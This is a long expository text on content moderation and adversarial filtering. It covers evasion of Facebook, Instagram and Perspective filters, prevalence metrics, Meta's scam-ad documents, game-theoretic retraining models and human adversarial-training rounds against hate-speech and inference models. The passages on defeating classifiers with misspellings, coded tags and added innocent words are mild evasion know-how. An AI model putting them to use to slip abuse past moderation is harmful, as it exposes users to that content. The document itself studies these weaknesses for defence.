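On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook reported that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before the company removed it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

Copies spread much further. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million of them, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload. Up to 300,000, or about a fifth, got past that initial check. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had edited the video to defeat matching, while others had filmed a screen or recorded a television broadcast, perhaps without thinking about the filter. Facebook added audio matching to catch screen recordings that looked different from the original.

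Once Facebook had a version's code, it could easily block later copies of that version, but a new edit could still get through until someone found it. Training a classifier to recognize the original broadcast was harder, because Facebook had few examples of such attacks, and a lot of harmless footage, such as video games, looked similar.

In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 by communities that promoted eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of their tags and put warnings on others. Members responded by misspelling the tags, and the misspellings became more complex over time. The communities that used them had 15% to 30% more participation and support, and their posts contained more references to self-harm. The study could not show that moderation caused this, because the most committed members may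 have been the most willing to adopt new spellings.

A coded word has to be understandable to its intended readers, so moderators can learn it too. But blocking it may also block innocent uses, especially if it is an ordinary word or an emoji. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its newer systems can follow regional code words and changing slang. It expects such codes, including those used to sell drugs, to keep evolving.

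In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered insulting sentences and submitted them to Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. Misspelling a word or putting a full stop in the middle of it typically lowered the score from 80–90% to 20% or less, though a person could still read the insult. The researchers chose their own examples, so the results don't measure how often users exploited this weakness.

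Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues ran a broader test in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research and found that each worked well only on the kind of data it was trained on. Typos, missing spaces and added innocent words such as "love" could all defeat the classifiers, much as added innocent words had defeated spam filters. Models that read individual characters were harder to defeat than models that read whole words. Retraining on altered examples helped but did not remove the weakness. The study tested single rounds of attack and repair, while later projects trained hate-speech models over several rounds.

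### Counting what people see

Removals can rise because a platform's filter has improved or because users have posted more abuse, so in 2018 Facebook began publishing prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The measure counts views because, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), a hateful post seen a million times in ten minutes does far more harm than one seen ten times in half an hour.

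Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling views and asking people to label what was on the screen. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. The estimate covers posts that the company finds too late, posts waiting for review, posts that reviewers wrongly leave up and posts that nobody detects (Facebook, 2019).

Another common figure, the proactive rate, leaves out the last two groups. It is the share of removed posts that the platform found before anyone reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, it rose from 23.6% in the first report to over 97% in 2021. Media Matters, a campaign group, highlighted leaked documents from March 2021 in which Facebook staff estimated that the company acted on only about 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures could be correct. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, 39 of which it found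 before anyone reported them. Its proactive rate is 97.5%, but 960 posts are still up. Rosen acknowledged in 2021 that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and argued that prevalence also reflects Facebook's efforts to show doubtful posts to fewer people.

Prevalence is difficult to measure when violations are rare. A simple random sample would need about 1.2 million views to establish, with 95% confidence, that between 0.07% and 0.08% of all views break a rule. A platform needs fewer if it samples suspicious posts more heavily and corrects for doing so. Labelling errors are harder to deal with. If the true figure is 0.08% and reviewers wrongly mark two in every 10,000 harmless views as violations, the measured prevalence is 0.10%, a quarter higher than the true figure.

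An average can hide who sees the abuse. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who views 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days, but a person targeted with it might see it every hour. Prevalence also doesn't measure severity.

Outsiders have little access to the underlying samples. Advisers Facebook consulted found its measures reasonable and asked for more openness about how it detects violations, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Media Matters objected that nobody could independently verify the 2021 hate-speech figure. By then, Facebook had promised an audit by the accounting firm EY.

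### What the published series show

YouTube uses a similar measure called the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, reviewers examine a sample of views, excluding spam, and estimate the share that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules.

The table's early figures for nudity and graphic violence come from Rosen's 2018 post and HubSpot. The first hate speech figures are from Culliford and Paul's *Facebook offers up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence on its platform* (2020), and the first bullying figures are from Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Later bullying figures are from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement* (2022) and *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), which also covers late 2024. The latest figures for nudity and violence are from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement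 Report* (2026). YouTube's figures are from The Verge Today's *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat* and YouTube (2021).

| Share of views | First figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Facebook | 0.07–0.09% (early 2018) | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025), 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.22–0.27% (early 2018) | 0.06–0.07% (late 2024), 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q3 2020) | about 0.05% (Q2 2021) |
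| Bullying, Facebook | 0.14–0.15% (Q3 2021) | 0.08% (Q3 2022), 0.07–0.08% (Q1 2025) |
| All violations except spam, YouTube | 0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.16–0.18% (Q4 2020) |

Several kinds of abuse became much rarer soon after the platforms began publishing figures. Rosen credited better and more widely used AI with a significant part of the fall in hate speech. YouTube also linked the fall on its own platform to machine learning. But the longest-running figures have not fallen steadily. Nudity on Facebook was about as common in mid-2026 as in early 2018, and graphic violence was almost back at its first published level.

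Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement and reducing nudity in the first half of 2026. But in March it announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, so the fall in nudity may partly reflect a change in measurement.

### When the rules change

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove fewer posts. It kept searching for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for milder ones. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence level at which others could remove content. Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one to two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes.

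By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that this was partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake. If it removes only 500 at the same error rate, it makes 75 mistakes, half as many as before.

Meta said that prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most kinds of abuse. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Graphic violence rose more and kept changing, and Meta explained the changes differently each time. The explanations below come from its reports, including *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

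| Period | Graphic violence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More violent posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
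| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share tripled in about 18 months, but Meta did not mention people learning to evade the filter in any of its explanations. Some of the increase was real and some came from labelling, and the published figures are too coarse to separate the two. Instagram's nudity figure also rose in the second quarter of 2025, but Meta attributed the whole rise to better measurement.

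Changing the rules can have a similar effect. In early 2025 YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, so some videos that had been acceptable became violations. Its violative view rate then rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

Meta moved in the other direction on hate speech in January 2025, when it began allowing some statements it had previously banned. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers an outside study from 2026 that reported a steep rise in both threats and hate speech. Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. The findings could differ because the researchers and Meta used different definitions, or because one counted posts and the other counted views.

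A platform could separate the effects by labelling the same stored views under both sets of rules. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Violations per 10,000 views | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 | 8 |
| Second year | 14 | 9 |

If the platform changes its rules between the two years, its published figure falls from 12 to 9, an apparent 25% improvement, even though violations became more common under either set of rules. A classifier trained on the first year's labels would also keep removing posts that the platform now allows until someone corrected those labels.

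### Mistakes and appeals

Prevalence does not measure how many posts a platform wrongly removes. In December 2025 Meta began publishing its worldwide precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of the removed content. Two people may check an item, and a third settles any disagreement.

Meta first reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026 the figures averaged around 91% and 92%, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People had posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

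The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish estimated error rates for their automated systems and to let users challenge decisions. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions in roughly the first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned about half of the platforms' decisions in the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed.

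These percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision is wrong, and those who go on to an outside body are a smaller and more determined group. Many others may accept a mistaken removal because appealing takes effort. Meta's precision sample avoids this bias, but Meta's own reviewers decide which decisions were correct.

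The right moderation decision can also depend on a country's laws. Meta (2025) explains that when a European authority orders Facebook to act against a post, Facebook first checks whether the post breaks its own rules. If it doesn't, Facebook reviews the order and may block the post only in the country where it is allegedly illegal.

### Scam advertising and the price of an error

Unlike email providers, which earn nothing from delivering spam, platforms earn money from every scam advertisement they show. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (Jeff Horwitz, Reuters, November 2025) describes internal documents in which Meta projected in late 2024 that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. In another document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements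 a day.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Meta charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which were meant to discourage scams but also earned the company more from each advertisement.

A threshold of 95% makes sense under the rule used earlier for spam if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a scammer. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being scammers, Meta would keep all of them at that threshold, including about 90 scammers, to protect about 10 honest businesses. A better classifier would put fewer advertisers in this uncertain group, but Meta could also have banned more scammers by lowering the threshold.

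The documents suggest that revenue influenced such decisions. According to one from February 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from an estimated 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% at the end of 2025 and 5.8% at the end of 2027.

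Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He said that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asked federal regulators to investigate, and the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta said it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither figure measures how many scams people still saw. The removal count also cannot be compared directly with the 15 billion a day, because one advertisement may appear millions of times.

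Meta has also targeted the groups behind the scams. In 2025 it removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. In 2026 it worked with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and other companies on an operation that removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and contributed to 63 arrests. In its August report, Meta described signs that the Southeast Asian centres were moving to other countries under pressure, and concluded that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

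## What theory and controlled rounds say about repeated retraining, 2004 to 2026

On a large platform the rules, the users and the attackers all change at once, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of retraining from published figures. Some have therefore modeled the contest between filter and attacker as a game with fixed rules and calculated how it ends. Others have paid people to attack a model, retrained it on the attacks, and had people attack it again.

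### A spammer who counts the cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game in which both the operator and the spammer face trade-offs. The operator loses when the filter misses spam or blocks legitimate mail. The spammer gains from each message that gets through but loses something with every change, because a message altered too much no longer sells anything.

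The filter uses naive Bayes. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a message's score below the threshold. If those changes would cost more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

The operator can then reason backwards. An innocent-looking message m may be ordinary mail or spam in disguise, so the improved filter replaces the usual probability of seeing m in spam with

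P′(m | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as m.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, which has 481 spam messages. The table shows how many each filter missed when blocking a ham message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer may do | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the filter that expects changes |
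|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could add words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter, while the improved filter did as well as if nobody had attacked it. The improved filter also blocked no legitimate messages in that test, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two. The spammer would rarely send obvious spam unaltered, so a message that looked like obvious spam was more likely to be legitimate.

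These results depend on strong assumptions: each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's weights but believes the operator expects no attack, and nobody has tampered with the operator's initial training mail. A spammer who found a kind of change the operator had not listed would face something closer to the ordinary filter.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer still treating each new filter as ordinary naive Bayes. In the version with added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, which then became common in spam and stopped looking innocent. When the spammer dropped them, little of the next round's spam contained them, and they looked innocent again. Each new model learned only from the latest round's mail, so nothing the previous model had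 learned carried over.

### Filters built for a spammer who moves second

Economists call a game in which one side commits itself and the other then reacts a Stackelberg game. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) applied this idea to filters. The operator publishes a filter with weights w, and the senders choose the changes that best suit them, balancing the cost of being blocked against the cost of altering their messages. The operator therefore looks for the weights that minimize

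the filter's loss on the mail that senders would produce in response to w.

Earlier researchers often assumed that the spammer wants to do the operator as much harm as possible. Brückner and Scheffer thought this too pessimistic, since a fraudster wants money and gains nothing from the operator's losses themselves.

One version of their game has a simple solution in which all senders shift their messages the same distance towards the side that the filter accepts. An ordinary support vector machine tries to keep a margin of 1 between its boundary and the examples on either side. Here the filter needs a margin of 1 + κ for spam and only 1 − κ for ham, where κ is larger when messages are easier to change. The wider margin for spam leaves room for it to move towards the boundary.

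The researchers tested their filters on four collections of mail sorted by date. They repeatedly drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in each collection, trained a filter on them, and ran it unchanged on all the later mail. One collection covered nearly three years of mail from an email provider, and another covered seven years of mailing lists with spam from Guenter's archive. They split each collection's later mail into 20 parts, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods.

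The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of these comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It had little advantage on the 2007 TREC collection, which covers about three months, probably because the mail hardly changed in that time. Its advantage on the email provider's mail shrank with more training messages.

Planning for an opponent therefore seems to slow a filter's decay, at least when the filter has few examples to learn from. But the senders of this stored mail had never seen the filters, so the test could not show how the filters would do against someone who had studied them. It also did not compare planning ahead with regular retraining.

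A spammer in this game knows the whole filter, whereas mail providers and card companies keep most of their defences secret. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied a game in which both sides move at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice. In the 2011 tests, an earlier filter based on simultaneous moves did about as well as the best Stackelberg filter, losing 16 comparisons and winning 14, so the assumed order of moves made little difference on stored mail.

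### Raising the bar for everyone

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) examined a broader version of the problem in *Strategic Classification*. In their model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" may spend money or effort to change his attributes before the Jury judges him. In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

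Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books do well, a book costs £10, and a place at the school is worth £400 to any family. A family will spend less than £400, so it will buy at most 39 books. If the school requires 139 books, a family with 100 buys 39 more and gets in. A family with 99 would need 40, which would cost as much as the place is worth, so it doesn't buy them. The school admits exactly the pupils it wanted and never needs to change the requirement. However, families with 100 to 138 books have to buy more to get in. Honest email senders face a similar burden when providers tighten authentication rules.

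Hardt and colleagues proved that a fast learning method can get as close as desired to the best possible result if the costs of changing are "separable". This means that the cost of moving from x to y has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)),

so it depends on a value for the starting point and a value for the destination. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best result is NP-hard, which rules out a fast method for all cases unless P = NP.

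*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they make moving between any two points free in at least one direction. If one spammer sells watches and another sells pills, switching to the other's product would cost each of them something, which separable costs do not allow.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer could easily change the number of words but would lose income by removing a link or phone number. Their classifier beat a support vector machine when reviewers did even a little gaming, and it still did so when those assumptions were somewhat wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated the set-up and found that gaming cut the accuracy of a model that ignored it from 81% to about 54%,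 compared with 50% for guessing. Both tests simulated gaming with a formula, so the drop measures what a perfectly informed spammer could do under the formula's assumptions. Real spammers may do less or may find changes that the formula leaves out.

An operator who does not know the costs can try to learn them over many rounds. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes a method for doing so and compares its average loss with that of the best single classifier the operator could have chosen in hindsight. The method converges on the solution to the game if the opponents in every round come from the same population, which is not the case when spammers invent new methods or bring in new people.

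### When ordinary retraining settles

In these games the operator plans for the opponent's reaction, whereas most of the operators in earlier sections retrained on whatever data arrived. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this kind of retraining converges. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes a default more likely.

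Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the operator uses that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on an item z. Retraining chooses

next θ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(last θ).

A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it provokes. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three quantities:

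- The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd, measured as the average distance one would have to move the items to turn one set of data into the other.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit, so a small change in the data cannot move the best fit far.
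- The smoothness, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how much the data shift when the model changes, β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Two models a distance d apart lead to data that differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd and moves the best fit by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about 1,000.

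Suppose a filter estimates how many innocent words, in hundreds, spammers add to an average message. Spammers add 100 words whatever happens, plus e words for every word that the filter allows for. If the loss is the squared error, ½(z − θ)², the best estimate is the average of the latest mail, so

next estimate = 1 + e × last estimate.

The slope of this loss is θ − z, which changes by one unit for each unit of change in θ or z, so γ and β are both 1. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) calculates the same values for this loss. The sensitivity is the absolute value of e, so the theorem requires e to be between −1 and 1.

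| Round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | 0 |
| Long run | settles at 2 | grows without limit | alternates |

With e = 0.5, spammers end up adding 200 words and the filter expects exactly 200, so further retraining changes nothing. With e = 1.2, each side's reaction more than offsets the other's, and the padding grows until something outside the model stops it, such as a limit on message length. With e = −1, spammers drop a word for every word that the filter expects, and retraining jumps back and forth across the stable point at 0.5.

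Sometimes there is no stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A spammer who switches a whole campaign to a new template once the old one stops getting through behaves much as the outcome does in this example. If thousands of spammers switch at different times, the mail as a whole may change more gradually, and retraining is more likely to settle.

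Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing, but it doesn't always fail. They simulated a bank that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who could alter 3 of their 10 recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. A method that adjusts the model by one small step per round also settled when reactions were weak, although none of those simulations met the condition in that method's theorem.

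Earlier research left open whether retraining in small steps requires people to react more weakly than full retraining does. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that small steps converge under the same condition, ε < γ/β, and can fail at or above that limit. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by replacing a large monthly update with many small ones.

### A stable filter can be a bad one

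A model at a stable point is the best fit to the data that result from using it, but using a different model might produce data that are easier to classify. The example below uses invented numbers for the share of spam that two filters miss.

| | Spam that filter A provokes | Spam that filter B provokes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by filter A | 10% | 3% |
| Missed by filter B | 12% | 4% |

Suppose an operator uses filter B, which misses 4% of spam. Retraining on the spam sent while B is in use favours filter A, which would have missed only 3% of it. Once the operator switches to A, spammers react and A misses 10%. Retraining now keeps A, because B would miss 12% of the new spam. The process has converged, but the operator would have missed less spam by keeping B.

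Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable point and the best model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two are close if the data react weakly. That guarantee can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable point is the worst possible model, and retraining reliably converges on it if ε is between γ/2β and γ/β.

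### Later extensions

Recent work has relaxed some of the conditions and made others more precise. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves convergence for a method that draws on more than one past round and can tolerate a somewhat stronger reaction than a method that uses only the latest. This fits the contest Dalvi and colleagues simulated, where forgetting the previous round kept the cycle going.

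Convergence can also be slow. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two known rates. In the faster case, the distance to the stable point shrinks by a constant factor each round. In the slower case, which involves random variation, the average squared distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, so halving the typical distance takes four times as many rounds. The 2026 *Unified Inference Framework* shows how to calculate confidence intervals for the stable point, which could help an operator judge whether a model is still moving towards it or only varying by chance.

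According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeated retraining is still not guaranteed to converge if strong convexity, smoothness or limited sensitivity is missing.

The basic theory also assumes that the same model provokes the same data whenever it is used, and this assumption may matter more for spam and fraud. Spammers would have to react to a filter in 2026 exactly as they would have in 2006, unaffected by botnets, new products or anything they had learned since. Suppose that in the padding example, with e = 0.5, spammers also raise their basic 100 words by 10 each round. The filter's estimate eventually rises by 20 words a round and stays 20 words too low for the next round of mail. The theorem's condition on sensitivity still holds, but the stable point keeps moving.

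### Old tricks, dropped patches and new tricks

The theory describes models whose settings change gradually. Many real patches each block a single trick, and in that case the outcome depends on how many tricks exist and whether the operator can keep every patch. Suppose spammers know three tricks, A, B and C, and use whichever the filter misses. After each round, the operator adds a patch for the trick that got through.

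In the second column below, the operator keeps every patch. In the third, each patch blocks one ham message in 1,000 and the operator will not lose more than one in 500, so the operator can keep only two patches and must drop the oldest to add another. In the last column, the operator can keep every patch, but spammers invent a new trick each round once they have used the first three.

| Round | Every patch kept | Room for two patches | New tricks keep coming |
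|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | C | C |
| 4 | none | A | D |
| 5 | none | B | E |
| 6 | none | C | F |

If there are only three tricks and patches are permanent, the operator finishes patching after three rounds. If the operator has room for only two patches, the same three tricks keep returning forever. If new tricks keep appearing, the operator never finishes and has to maintain a growing collection of patches.

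An operator who only counts missed spam cannot distinguish the last two columns, because one trick gets through every round in both. Checking new spam against the retired patches would show whether the tricks are old or new. If old tricks are returning, more precise patches that block less ham could let the operator keep all three at once and end the cycle. If the tricks are new, more precise patches would help only with those the operator has already seen. The tests of old SpamAssassin releases found hints of both patterns.

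A finite list can also be too long to work through in practice. Ten tricks that spammers can use in any combination give 1,024 possible versions of a message, counting the plain one. If each version needed its own patch and the operator wrote one a week, finishing would take almost 20 years. A classifier that learned to recognize each trick separately would need to learn only ten things, so the choice of features can determine whether the retraining loop ends soon enough to be useful. Costs can shorten the list too, since some disguises cost more than a delivered message is worth.

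### Four rounds against a hate-speech model

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran the retraining loop with people acting as the attackers. They began with a neural network trained on about 469,000 posts from 11 public collections. Over four months, 20 trained annotators tried to write hateful posts that the model would accept and harmless ones that it would flag. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the old and new posts.

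From the second round, half the entries were posts altered slightly to turn hateful content harmless or the reverse, for example by replacing an ethnic group with "the local council". The annotators also received a list of known weaknesses in the second round, and in the last two rounds they studied real hate sites for ideas. The project produced 41,255 entries.

The table shows how often the annotators fooled the model in each round, and how each round's model scored on test posts from the fourth round. None of the four models was trained on these test posts. The score averages performance on hateful and harmless posts, and 100 is perfect.

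| Round | Entries that fooled the model | Score on fourth-round test posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

The error rate halved and then stopped falling. Part of the early drop may come from the change in the task, because annotators could not check their alterations against the model as they wrote them. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the annotators were becoming more skilled, so the model may have kept improving during the later plateau while the posts got harder.

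The model itself seemed to be improving more slowly. Training on the third round's posts raised the score on the fourth round's test by only about one point. In a separate comparison that weighted every post equally, adding the fourth round's training posts did not raise the score, which was 72.9 with them and 73.9 without.

The results for individual kinds of hate are less encouraging than the overall result. Subtle expressions of hostility fooled the model 40% of the time in the second round, 54% in the third and 45% in the fourth. The rate for threats stayed at about 18%. Most of the overall improvement after the second round therefore came from harmless posts that the model no longer flagged.

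On HateCheck, an outside set of 3,728 test posts, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. Perspective, the Google service that misspellings had fooled in 2017, scored 77%. The rise is good evidence that the model improved on more than its own annotators' posts. But the weaknesses the annotators listed were largely the same ones HateCheck tests, and a high score on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks certain faults.

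The fourth model also wrongly flagged about 7% of HateCheck's harmless posts. If one post in 2,000 on a platform were hateful, that rate would produce about 140 false alarms for every hateful post. HateCheck's harmless posts are designed to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary posts would probably be lower. More than half of the annotators' entries were hateful, so the experiment did not reproduce this imbalance between harmless and hateful posts.

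In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues also found that the model did well when the same annotators had written both the training and test posts, but much worse on posts by people whose writing it had not been trained on. It had partly learned the habits of particular writers. From then on, they took about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training posts. If an operator's examples come mostly from a few prolific spammers, the filter could likewise learn those spammers' habits.

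### Twenty rounds of trick sentences

Four rounds are too few to distinguish a lasting plateau from a temporary one. Other researchers had run three rounds on a different task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports that the project added new kinds of passage in its third round, which makes its rounds hard to compare.

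Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds of the same task in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To keep conditions fixed, they used only ten short passages, on subjects such as yellow fever and Michael Faraday. In each round, online workers wrote 550 sentences about the passages and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model but not other people. The researchers then retrained the model on everything collected so far. For comparison, one group of workers attacked a model that never changed, and another wrote sentences without any model to attack.

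Workers fooled the unchanged model at a roughly constant rate, but they fooled the retrained model less and less often, even though their sentences became more complex. Retraining therefore improved the model faster than these workers adapted, at least on these ten passages.

The researchers also asked experts to write roughly 1,000 test sentences without trying to fool a model. On this test, training on ordinary sentences worked best for the first four rounds. By the twentieth, the model trained on attacks against its own latest version made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. A project that stopped after three or four rounds could have concluded that ordinary sentences were the better data to collect. The attack sentences cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues judged them the better value in the long run.

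The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, while people scored 93.2%, so the model still made more than twice as many errors. The researchers stopped at twenty rounds, with about 700 training sentences for each passage, because performance seemed to be levelling off.

The improvement did not carry over to other passages. On two outside collections, the models from all three groups did about as well as the original model had before the twenty rounds. The attack sentences did help a newer neural network on the same ten passages, raising its accuracy from 69.1% to 85.8%. Ordinary sentences raised it to 83.1%, so the advantage of using attacks was smaller for this network. The workers had found weaknesses that several models shared, but only within a narrow subject, and spammers can change the subject of their messages.

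### What paid attackers leave out

When a fixed team of annotators fools a model less often, the model may have improved or the team may have run out of ideas. Spammers who run out of ideas can give up, and others with new ideas can take their place. Incentives also differ, since the annotators earned a bonus for each success, while spammers make their living by getting messages through. Hotmail's spammers kept watching their test accounts during a mailing, whereas the annotators stopped when the project ended.

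The organizers also limited what the attackers could do. Vidgen and colleagues required realistic posts and banned those that repeated one template with only the target changed, although most spam repeats a template. In both experiments other people checked the labels before retraining, so there was no poisoning and hardly any label delay. Wallace and colleagues finished each round in about a day, whereas a bank may wait a month to learn that a payment was fraudulent.

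Finally, the attackers had only one target, so the experiments could not measure displacement. When attackers move to other targets, a mail provider's error rate can fall even if its filter has not improved.

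## Neural networks and language models on both sides, 2015 to 2026

Few spammers are willing to give up on Gmail, Google's email service, so spammers moving to other targets probably distort its record less than a small provider's. Google has published figures on Gmail's filter for more than a decade, but it has usually measured different things each time.

### What Gmail's figures count

Google (2013) said user feedback made it possible to filter out "well over 99% of incoming spam". Google (2015) announced that a neural network was helping to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail, and gave two new measures. In an announcement apparently from 2019, Google reported the catch rate again and added a daily volume. The 15 billion in the table comes from Google's October 2023 announcement of its bulk-sender rules, and the 20% from a December 2024 post about holiday scams. The last figure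 is from Ramírez (2026), *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*.

| Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Well over 99% | Incoming spam filtered out |
| 2015 | Under 0.1% | Spam as a share of the average inbox |
| 2015 | Under 0.05% | Wanted mail that lands in the spam folder |
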